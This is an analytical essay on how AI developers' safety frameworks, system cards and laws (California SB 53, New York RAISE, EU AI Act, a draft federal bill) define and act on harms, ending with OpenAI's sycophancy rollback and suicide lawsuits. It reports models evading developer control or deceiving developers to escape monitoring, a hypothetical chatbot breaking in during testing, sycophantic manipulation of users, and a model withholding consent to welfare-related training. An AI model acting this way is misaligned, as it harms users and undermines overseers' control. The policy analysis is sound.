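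Outside reviewers may examine whether a Risk Report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They may also say where they disagree and suggest how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They judge the redactions too, using a version from which Anthropic has removed only what it must for legal reasons. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they are free to publish criticism as long as they respect confidentiality.

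However, the policy requires this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information needed to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review, a power that Anthropic (2026) added in April. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so they normally start after the chief executive has approved it. They cannot veto a release, though their comments can embarrass the company.

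An outside test of one model can be narrower still. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI, tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The test covered only one danger on Anthropic's list. METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment.

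### What a system card tests and what follows

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public and blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both and is more than 200 pages long. The account below draws on the card and the RSP.

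| Harm | Tested? | Threshold? | Stated consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, by experts, novices and automated tests | Yes, two | Stronger safeguards, access controls and security |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, two tiers outside the RSP | Tiers inform the safeguards needed before broad release |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; delay in two situations |
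| Bias | Yes, including political bias | None in the RSP | None in the RSP |
| Child safety | Yes | None in the RSP | None in the RSP |
| User wellbeing | Yes, on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | None in the RSP | None in the RSP |
| Effects on third parties | Partly, through misuse and unauthorized attacks | Only through catastrophic risks and the cyber tiers | As for those risks |
| Societal effects | Partly, through election and influence tests | Yes, for harmful manipulation, outside the RSP | Anthropic called the result inconclusive |
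| The model's own welfare | Yes | None in the RSP | None in the RSP |

OpenAI's cards divide harms in a similar way. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August, OpenAI rated the new versions High in cybersecurity and biology, which triggered a set of safeguards. It also tested their responses on mental health, using the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way. An earlier addendum to the GPT-5 card introduced tests for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches no consequence to a bad score on either.

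The Claude card has no section on lost jobs. Its chapter on capabilities does cover abilities that might displace workers, with tests of legal work and other professional tasks.

Anthropic disclosed some unflattering results for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and released both models. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website improved its responses. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 showed that the model had become worse at handling conversations about tracking and surveillance, where the likely victim is a third party. As an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

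In the manipulation test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training planned and ran simulated influence campaigns well enough to score in the range for Tier 2, the compliance framework's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it no longer separates strong models) and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but Anthropic was also unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold for known biological weapons, and it treated them as if they had. It could have done the same for manipulation while it built a better test.

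### How a score becomes a decision

Even when a harm has a threshold, a single score rarely establishes whether a model has crossed it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic took these results to support its view that the model *may* have crossed the threshold for known weapons.

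For novel weapons, the company relied more on expert opinion. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it the top score, which meant its insights were comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest the model may come close to replacing scarce expertise, but Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold, citing its weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still applied its expanded biological safeguards.

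In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who also criticized OpenAI's framework, reviewed the card for the next version. He agreed that the model was below the novel weapons threshold but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. Graders had estimated that teams would need 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but readers have no threshold figure to compare these estimates with.

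Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the automated research threshold, which is double the past rate of progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate seems almost impossible to reconcile with Anthropic's decision, but the two may rest on different measures. If METR compared Anthropic's progress with what it would have been without AI tools, its estimate could be right even if progress was less than double the past trend.

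The dispute matters because the same threshold determines whether a model is "highly capable". Crossing it would trigger the possible commitments to delay and could require an outside review. Anthropic's interpretation of its own threshold therefore helps decide whether outsiders can check that interpretation. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold had become more subjective than it would like. It wrote a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed that version. The same reasoning would support outside review in close cases.

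In these examples, a worrying result affects who can use a model more than whether it is released. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a cybersecurity request, an older model usually answers instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept separate more and less restricted versions in November. Organizations can apply for the less restricted version. OpenAI likewise planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first.

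This is often better than simply releasing a system or refusing to, since defenders need strong tools too. It works only if the danger lies in requests that a filter can recognize. No filter could distinguish the conversations through which Parley slowly shifts opinion from its ordinary ones. A filter also could not protect a tutor who loses work because an AI system gives students innocent lessons.

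### The model as a possible victim

Anthropic also assesses whether training and use might harm the model itself, which is unusual. The welfare chapter for Mythos 5.1 takes up 27 pages, while the sections on child safety, mental health, bias and elections take up 13 in total. Page counts are a crude measure of priority, and a new subject needs more explanation, but Anthropic clearly takes the subject seriously.

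Anthropic interviewed the model repeatedly about its circumstances, gave it choices between tasks and looked for signs of distress in training and use. Its answers were mildly positive and highly consistent. In use, it showed signs of negative feeling almost only after failing at a task. When researchers offered changes that might improve its welfare, it most often prioritized receiving information, such as being told about harmful mistakes.

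These interview answers are doubtful evidence of welfare, because a developer can train a model to give cheerful answers, and consistency would then show only that the training had worked. The model often included this caveat in its answers, and it most consistently withheld consent from training that would shape what it says about its welfare. This may reflect good reasoning or be another product of training, and the interviews cannot show which.

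The argument for doing the assessment anyway is that it takes few resources compared with what could be at stake if these systems do have experiences. It also gives researchers a record to compare with later models. The assessment shows that a developer can examine a harm without a reliable way to measure it, or even certainty that the victim can suffer. Being hard to measure is therefore a weak excuse for leaving out harms such as lost jobs or gradual persuasion.

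How directly the company causes the harm probably explains the difference better. Anthropic trains the model, sets its tasks and can change both, so it would have caused any harm to the model itself, but it cannot decide whether a school keeps its tutors. Even so, the wider scope has had limited effect. The RSP has no welfare threshold, so a finding that the model was distressed would appear in the card but have no stated effect on the release.

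### Disclosure without a release gate

One argument for disclosure is that it informs a company's own staff. A developer that has promised to publish a child safety result must first run the test, so its staff learn the result before the public does. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and has promised not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Many employees would therefore know if an executive ignored a bad result, and they could object.

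Public targets can also lead a company to complete safety work. Anthropic publishes a safety roadmap with goals it describes as public but not binding, which it hopes will work as a "forcing function". In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. This is modest evidence, since the company chose the goals and judged for itself whether it had met them.

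Disclosure is also useful where no sensible threshold exists. People disagree about what political neutrality is, so a rule that blocked any model above a certain level of bias would be hard to defend. If developers publish their bias test results, a school or newspaper can apply its own standard and choose another product. Critics can also notice when a new version is worse than the last.

The opposing argument is that this pressure comes late and that some of the people harmed can't apply it. Anthropic publishes a system card alongside each release, so outsiders start reading it when the model is already in use. Even Mowshowitz, who was quick, published two days after Mythos 5.2 came out. Customers can put pressure on Anthropic by taking their business elsewhere, but a stranger whom someone tracks with Claude's help can't, because they were never a customer.

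The developer also controls what it discloses. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether its models can help people evade DNA screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in a laboratory. That is a good reason, and the company announced it, but no outsider could have made the company keep the test if the reason had been bad. Competition may make this worse, because if frank disclosure reduces sales, a company has an incentive to choose tests that are less likely to reveal problems.

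Ethics review at the ICLR conference supports the skeptics, because few researchers whose papers were flagged changed their methods after a rejection or withdrawal. They could take their work elsewhere, much as a developer with no rule blocking release can publish a poor score and release the system anyway. The comparison isn't exact, since companies have customers and reputations to lose.

The published cards cannot settle the argument, because they describe only released models. If a developer held back a model over a bad child safety result, it might never publish a card. Anthropic also tests several versions during training, so it may have fixed problems that readers never saw. The disclosures above show that regressions in areas without a threshold did not stop those two releases. This is evidence against the optimistic view, but it doesn't show how often such findings delay a release.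 Developers could supply the missing evidence by reporting which test results led them to retrain, restrict or postpone a model.

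## How laws define the harms a regulator may act on

Companies can change their own safety frameworks without anyone's permission, but they can't amend a statute. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment to pause. Laws also give public officials power over developers, so legislators have to decide which harms justify using it. California and New York define those harms by numbers of casualties and dollar amounts, while the EU uses a general description.

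### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

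The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
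- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Injuries count alongside deaths, so 30 people killed and 21 seriously injured would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. If an attack destroyed $200 million of a bank's data and cut its market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count, which is well short of the threshold.

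The single-incident condition seems to apply to deaths as well as property damage. A lawyer could argue that it applies only to property damage, because the sentence is long and the condition comes at the end. But the list of things the model must have done for a harm to count is attached to the same words, so on that reading any 51 deaths would count, whatever the model did, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

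One of the definition's three exclusions covers risks from information that the public could already find, in much the same form, without using a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot). The exclusion applies if Parley, the imaginary chatbot, repeats a textbook page about toxins, but probably not if it assembles steps from two hundred papers into one protocol, because nobody could have found the protocol in that form. The developer also can't claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, since the rival's model is a foundation model too.

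California's definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover 100 deaths in a strike in which the military lawfully used a model. The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This gives the state a regular way to adjust which companies the law covers as the technology changes, but it has no similar process for "catastrophic risk", the term that determines which harms are covered.

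### New York follows California

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she did so on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to another firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to comply with the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

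An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Amendments replaced much of the text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes, and New York now uses California's concept of catastrophic risk. This change lowered the casualty threshold, although Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final law narrower and less punitive overall.

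New York's act differs from California's mainly in enforcement. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, the journal version of the alert). The office could perhaps use that power to clarify what counts as one incident, which California's statute doesn't define.

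Fisher Phillips also notes that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. A harm outside the RAISE Act may therefore fall under another statute, but that statute probably gives nobody a reason to examine a frontier model before release.

### The EU's open definition

Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because the model harms, or can reasonably be expected to harm, public health, fundamental rights, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

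This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold measures the size of the model rather than the harm.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes the definition more concrete. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

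Signatories to the Code must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to the interests named in the Act, such as public health and fundamental rights. They consider features of each risk, such as whether it grows with the model's capabilities or number of users, how fast it spreads, whether it sets off further harm and whether it can be reversed. They also consider possible sources of the risk, including the model's tendencies and how people use it. They then decide which risks are systemic and need a full assessment. The Code's examples of risks to consider include those to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes.

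The procedure can therefore cover harms that California's definition cannot, but the developer first decides which risks qualify, and it has less work to do if it finds few. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and its timetable let the Commission enforce them from August 2026.

American state bills define harm much more narrowly than international approaches do, though their documentation requirements are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the two share core priorities, especially in requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

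### Fifty-one deaths or a thousand

Suppose Parley attacks a hospital's computers without human oversight, and 51 patients die. Over the following year, it also attacks 1,000 small clinics on different days, and one patient dies in each attack. The model does the same kind of thing in both cases, but the deaths are grouped differently.

California's threshold is met only if a single incident kills more than 50 people. The hospital case meets it because 51 people die in one incident. The clinics case does not, because no incident kills more than one person, although the total number of deaths is almost twenty times as high. Twenty attacks that killed 50 people each would also fall short.

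| Definition | 51 deaths in one incident | 1,000 deaths in separate incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reached | Not reached |
| New York's RAISE Act, following California | Reached | Not reached |
| EU systemic risk | Arguable, since the harm must be able to spread at scale | Probably reached |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not reached | Not reached, because the minimum is "thousands" |
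| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Reached | Possibly reached, because it isn't limited to single incidents |

The severity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is far higher than California's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, it requires about 40 times as many casualties, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least 200 times as much damage. But unlike California's, it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If Parley's attacks killed 5,000 people one at a time, the deaths could meet OpenAI's threshold but not California's, so neither is stricter in every case.

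The single-incident condition has a sensible purpose, which is to keep a law about disasters from covering every popular app. Any product with a hundred million users will contribute to 51 deaths if people use it for long enough. Counting only deaths within a set period, such as one year, would be a less drastic way to do this.

Much also depends on what counts as a single "incident", which SB 53 doesn't settle. If one flawed software update led to all 1,000 attacks, a prosecutor could argue that the update was the incident and the deaths resulted from it. The developer would presumably reply that each attack was a separate incident.

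The law's reporting rule has a lower threshold. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. If Parley was out of its developer's control during the clinic attacks, the developer would have to report every death, even though none would meet the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk.

### Foreseeable harm and material contribution

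"Foreseeable" and "materially contribute" are legal versions of the causal proximity test. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer could have expected, and material contribution on how much difference the model made.

Neither term requires the model to be the last step before the harm or its main cause. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes SB 53 as covering a risk that use of a model "could cause" the harm, but the statute requires only a material contribution. Suppose a terrorist needs to complete ten steps to make a weapon, and Parley solves the two he could not. That is surely a material contribution, though he did most of the work and chose to attack. If Parley only corrected the spelling in his list of supplies, it would not be. The statute gives no percentage for deciding the cases in between.

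Under SB 53, a developer can share responsibility for a crime someone else commits, but the long-range effects clause bars US ethics boards from counting that kind of harm.

SB 53 therefore excludes some harms for reasons unrelated to causation. A developer could easily foresee that schools will replace tutors with Parley, and Parley would contribute materially to the tutors losing their jobs. But losing a job is neither an injury nor property damage, and teaching children is not one of the model behaviors the law lists.

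The EU's definition includes actual effects as well as foreseeable ones, so a new harm that surprised everyone can count once it has happened.

### Who may act, and when

Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. A developer violates the law by failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or by making misleading statements. Creating a catastrophic risk is not itself a violation. If a developer found such a risk, disclosed it and released the model in a way its framework allowed, SB 53 seems to give the state no grounds for a penalty, and it gives no official the power to block the release.

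The definition also affects which employee reports SB 53 protects. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned that Parley was encouraging self-harm would normally have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The Commission works under the broadest definition of harm and has the greatest power to act on it. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

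### What "imminent" excludes from Anthropic's draft bill

Congress has been considering whether federal officials should be able to block a model. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft's test requires a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

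Under the draft bill described by Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for a blocking order, which could halt a model for 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours.

The casualty and damage thresholds come from California, but California's definition doesn't require the risk to be imminent. Suppose an evaluator finds that Parley can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that the work would take a year. Nobody knows of anyone who is trying. The risk is foreseeable, severe and on the list, but a court could well decide that it isn't imminent.

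Waiting until the novice is growing the pathogen would make an order to block the model useless, because he would already have Parley's instructions. The requirement works better for a model that is loose in a computer network, because the model could do damage within minutes and switching it off might stop the damage.

A court could read "imminent" more broadly. US workplace safety law treats a danger as imminent if it could cause death or serious harm before ordinary enforcement could remove it. A court using that test might block Parley because no later remedy would work. It would still have to accept the model's release as the urgent event, even though the release could come a year before anyone dies.

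### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

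The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to restrict than it is now. Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

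Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He called the draft's treatment of state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

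Mowshowitz, who published Cimino's statement with his own answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), rejected the comparison with workplace safety. He argued that officials can weigh harms against benefits when dealing with ordinary hazards, but that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down and argue about it in court afterward.

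His argument about reversibility is stronger. If officials block a safe model for 45 days, the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a tool, but nobody can correct the mistake if officials fail to block a model that helps somebody start a pandemic. Officials could also abuse the power to block models, as Mowshowitz accepts, and Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch".

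In June, in the policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) had suggested a way to deal with both problems. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, the government could impose a remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under another option, an agency could sue to stop further deployments if a required evaluation was missing or the evaluator had too little time or access. The agency would then have to show that the developer lacked evidence of safety, which is much easier than proving that a disaster is imminent.

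A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model without first persuading a judge. According to CFO Dive, the department could act on its own written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials would still have to explain why the danger is imminent, even if the weapon in question takes a year to build.

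### What the White House auditors will examine

Little is known about which harms the promised auditors will examine under the September 2026 White House accord. Stan reported that their task is to "monitor model safety", which could cover only weapons and cyberattacks or could also include self-harm and fraud.

Unless the government sets a common scope, each company's contract with its auditor may determine which harms the audit covers. A company could then reuse the list of catastrophic risks it already assesses for California, and the audit would provide a second opinion on those risks but cover no others. Brundage and colleagues proposed wider audits that would include addiction to AI and harm to third parties, but the pledge, as Stan described it, does not require them.

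### Numbers or general descriptions?

One argument for a numerical definition is that it limits officials. If an agency could block any model that threatened "society as a whole", an administration could use that power against a chatbot whose political answers it disliked. It would be much harder to claim that those answers amounted to a cyberattack with 51 victims. Numbers also help developers, who can plan for a specific list of disasters more easily than for anything a regulator might later call systemic.

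However, a casualty threshold provides less certainty than it seems to. A reviewer has to decide before release, and no test can distinguish a model that will contribute to 49 deaths from one that will contribute to 51. In practice, reviewers can only ask whether a certain kind of disaster is plausible, so the law's list of pathways to disaster affects the outcome more than the threshold does. The threshold is most useful after a disaster has happened.

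An open definition covers more harms, but it can be difficult to enforce. Parley's developer could write three pages arguing that its effect on public mental health is not systemic. To overrule it, the Commission would have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced models, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The developer's lawyers could dispute each of those conditions.

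Legislators can use different definitions of harm for different powers. An unnecessary report takes up some of a company's staff time, while wrongly blocking a model could make the company lose a product, so it makes sense to require less harm for a report than for a blocking order. The proposals have been moving this way. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, only one, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, requires no actual harm. Anthropic's June framework has two, because it adds the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) even if nobody gets hurt. The FRONTIER Act has three, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, which observes that the government would see a lot but could still act only on large events.

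### Which of Parley's harms each law reaches

The table assumes that New York's act follows California's definition and that Anthropic's draft stays as Politico published it.

| Harm | California and New York | EU | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | No | Possibly, as a risk to public mental health | No |
| Fraud | No, because a user directs it | Possibly, if it spreads at scale | No |
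| Biological weapon | Yes | Yes, a named risk | Yes, if imminent |
| Shifted opinions | No | Possibly, as manipulation or a risk to democratic processes | No |
| Displaced tutors | No | Doubtful | No |
| Break-in during testing | Right kind of conduct, but too little damage | Yes, as evidence about two named risks | Only if it threatened far greater damage |

Self-harm does not meet the test in California's SB 53, even if thousands of people die. California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and SB 53 does not list that crime. Families can still sue the developer.

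Fraud comes closer to counting, because the list includes theft by false pretense. If Parley ran a swindle without human oversight and took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would reach $2 billion, and the dispute would be over whether this was one incident. In the original example, a user has Parley write the messages. The harm doesn't count because the user committing the fraud provides human oversight.

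Whether the EU's rules cover the shift in opinion depends on intent. The Code describes harmful manipulation as a *strategic* distortion of beliefs or behavior, which fits a propaganda campaign better than a gradual drift that nobody planned. Parley's developer would have to notice the drift and then identify it as a separate risk to democratic processes. The tutors' lost income is even less likely to be covered, because one occupation's losses are probably too small to threaten the EU's economic security.

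The break-in is the kind of conduct SB 53 lists, since Parley carries out a cyberattack without oversight. But the harm counts only if the attack causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If nobody was hurt and Parley did not deceive its developer, the company would not have to report the intrusion to the state. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to take the break-in into account when assessing cyber offense and loss of control, however little damage it did.

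## Harm to users that builds up over many conversations

A chatbot that agrees with whatever its users tell it is not a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track agreeableness. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, behave this way. The company began to withdraw the update three days after it had reached all users.

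Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

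### The tests the update passed

During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so the new score weakened the influence of the score that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they caused the sycophancy.

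Before launch, automated tests measured the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

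The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. Training on those same ratings had helped to cause the fault, so the model would naturally do well on them.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk for a while. The release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance.

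The company therefore had to weigh a vague worry against favorable numbers, and it launched because users liked the model. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since a developer that stopped for every uneasy tester might never release anything, but this update was routine and had no obvious deadline. OpenAI could have waited a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

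### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception, unreliability, an unsuitable personality and hallucination (stating false things as fact), as possible reasons to block a launch. The company said it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

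OpenAI's promise to act on testers' judgment matters most because it lets the company stop a release over a problem it hasn't measured, whereas the Preparedness Framework's main list includes only dangers that OpenAI can measure. However, OpenAI set no score or number of complaints that would require it to stop a release, so a future team could make the same mistake.

The review had covered malicious users far better than lonely ones. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

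### What families and users allege

The faulty update lasted only days, but plaintiffs in most of the lawsuits against chatbot companies describe a chatbot drawing a person into despair or delusion over weeks or months.

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. If that is true, the failure was in how the system responded to the warning.

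By November 2025, a motion had asked for one California court to handle eight lawsuits over ChatGPT together. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of those five suits accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which is a crime in California.

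A later suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas he had not asked about. When he began to express suicidal thoughts, it allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

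Some of the alleged victims never used the chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and then himself (Fortune, 2025). In another case, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini sent his son, Jonathan Gavalas, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, during a series of delusions that ended in the son's suicide (O'Brien, 2026). A review that considers only users' wellbeing would miss the harm that a deluded user might do to others.

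Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and reinforce a delusion in the next. It would still pass a test that checked only whether it recommended a hotline.

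Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged.

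### What the courts have decided

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot caused a death, and judges have so far decided whether the cases can go ahead. The most important early ruling came in a suit against Google and Character.AI, a company that offers conversations with invented characters. Megan Garcia brought the suit in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed her claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not establish the facts, because at that stage a judge asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations are true.

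A trial might have done so, but the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The companies also agreed in principle to settle other families' suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

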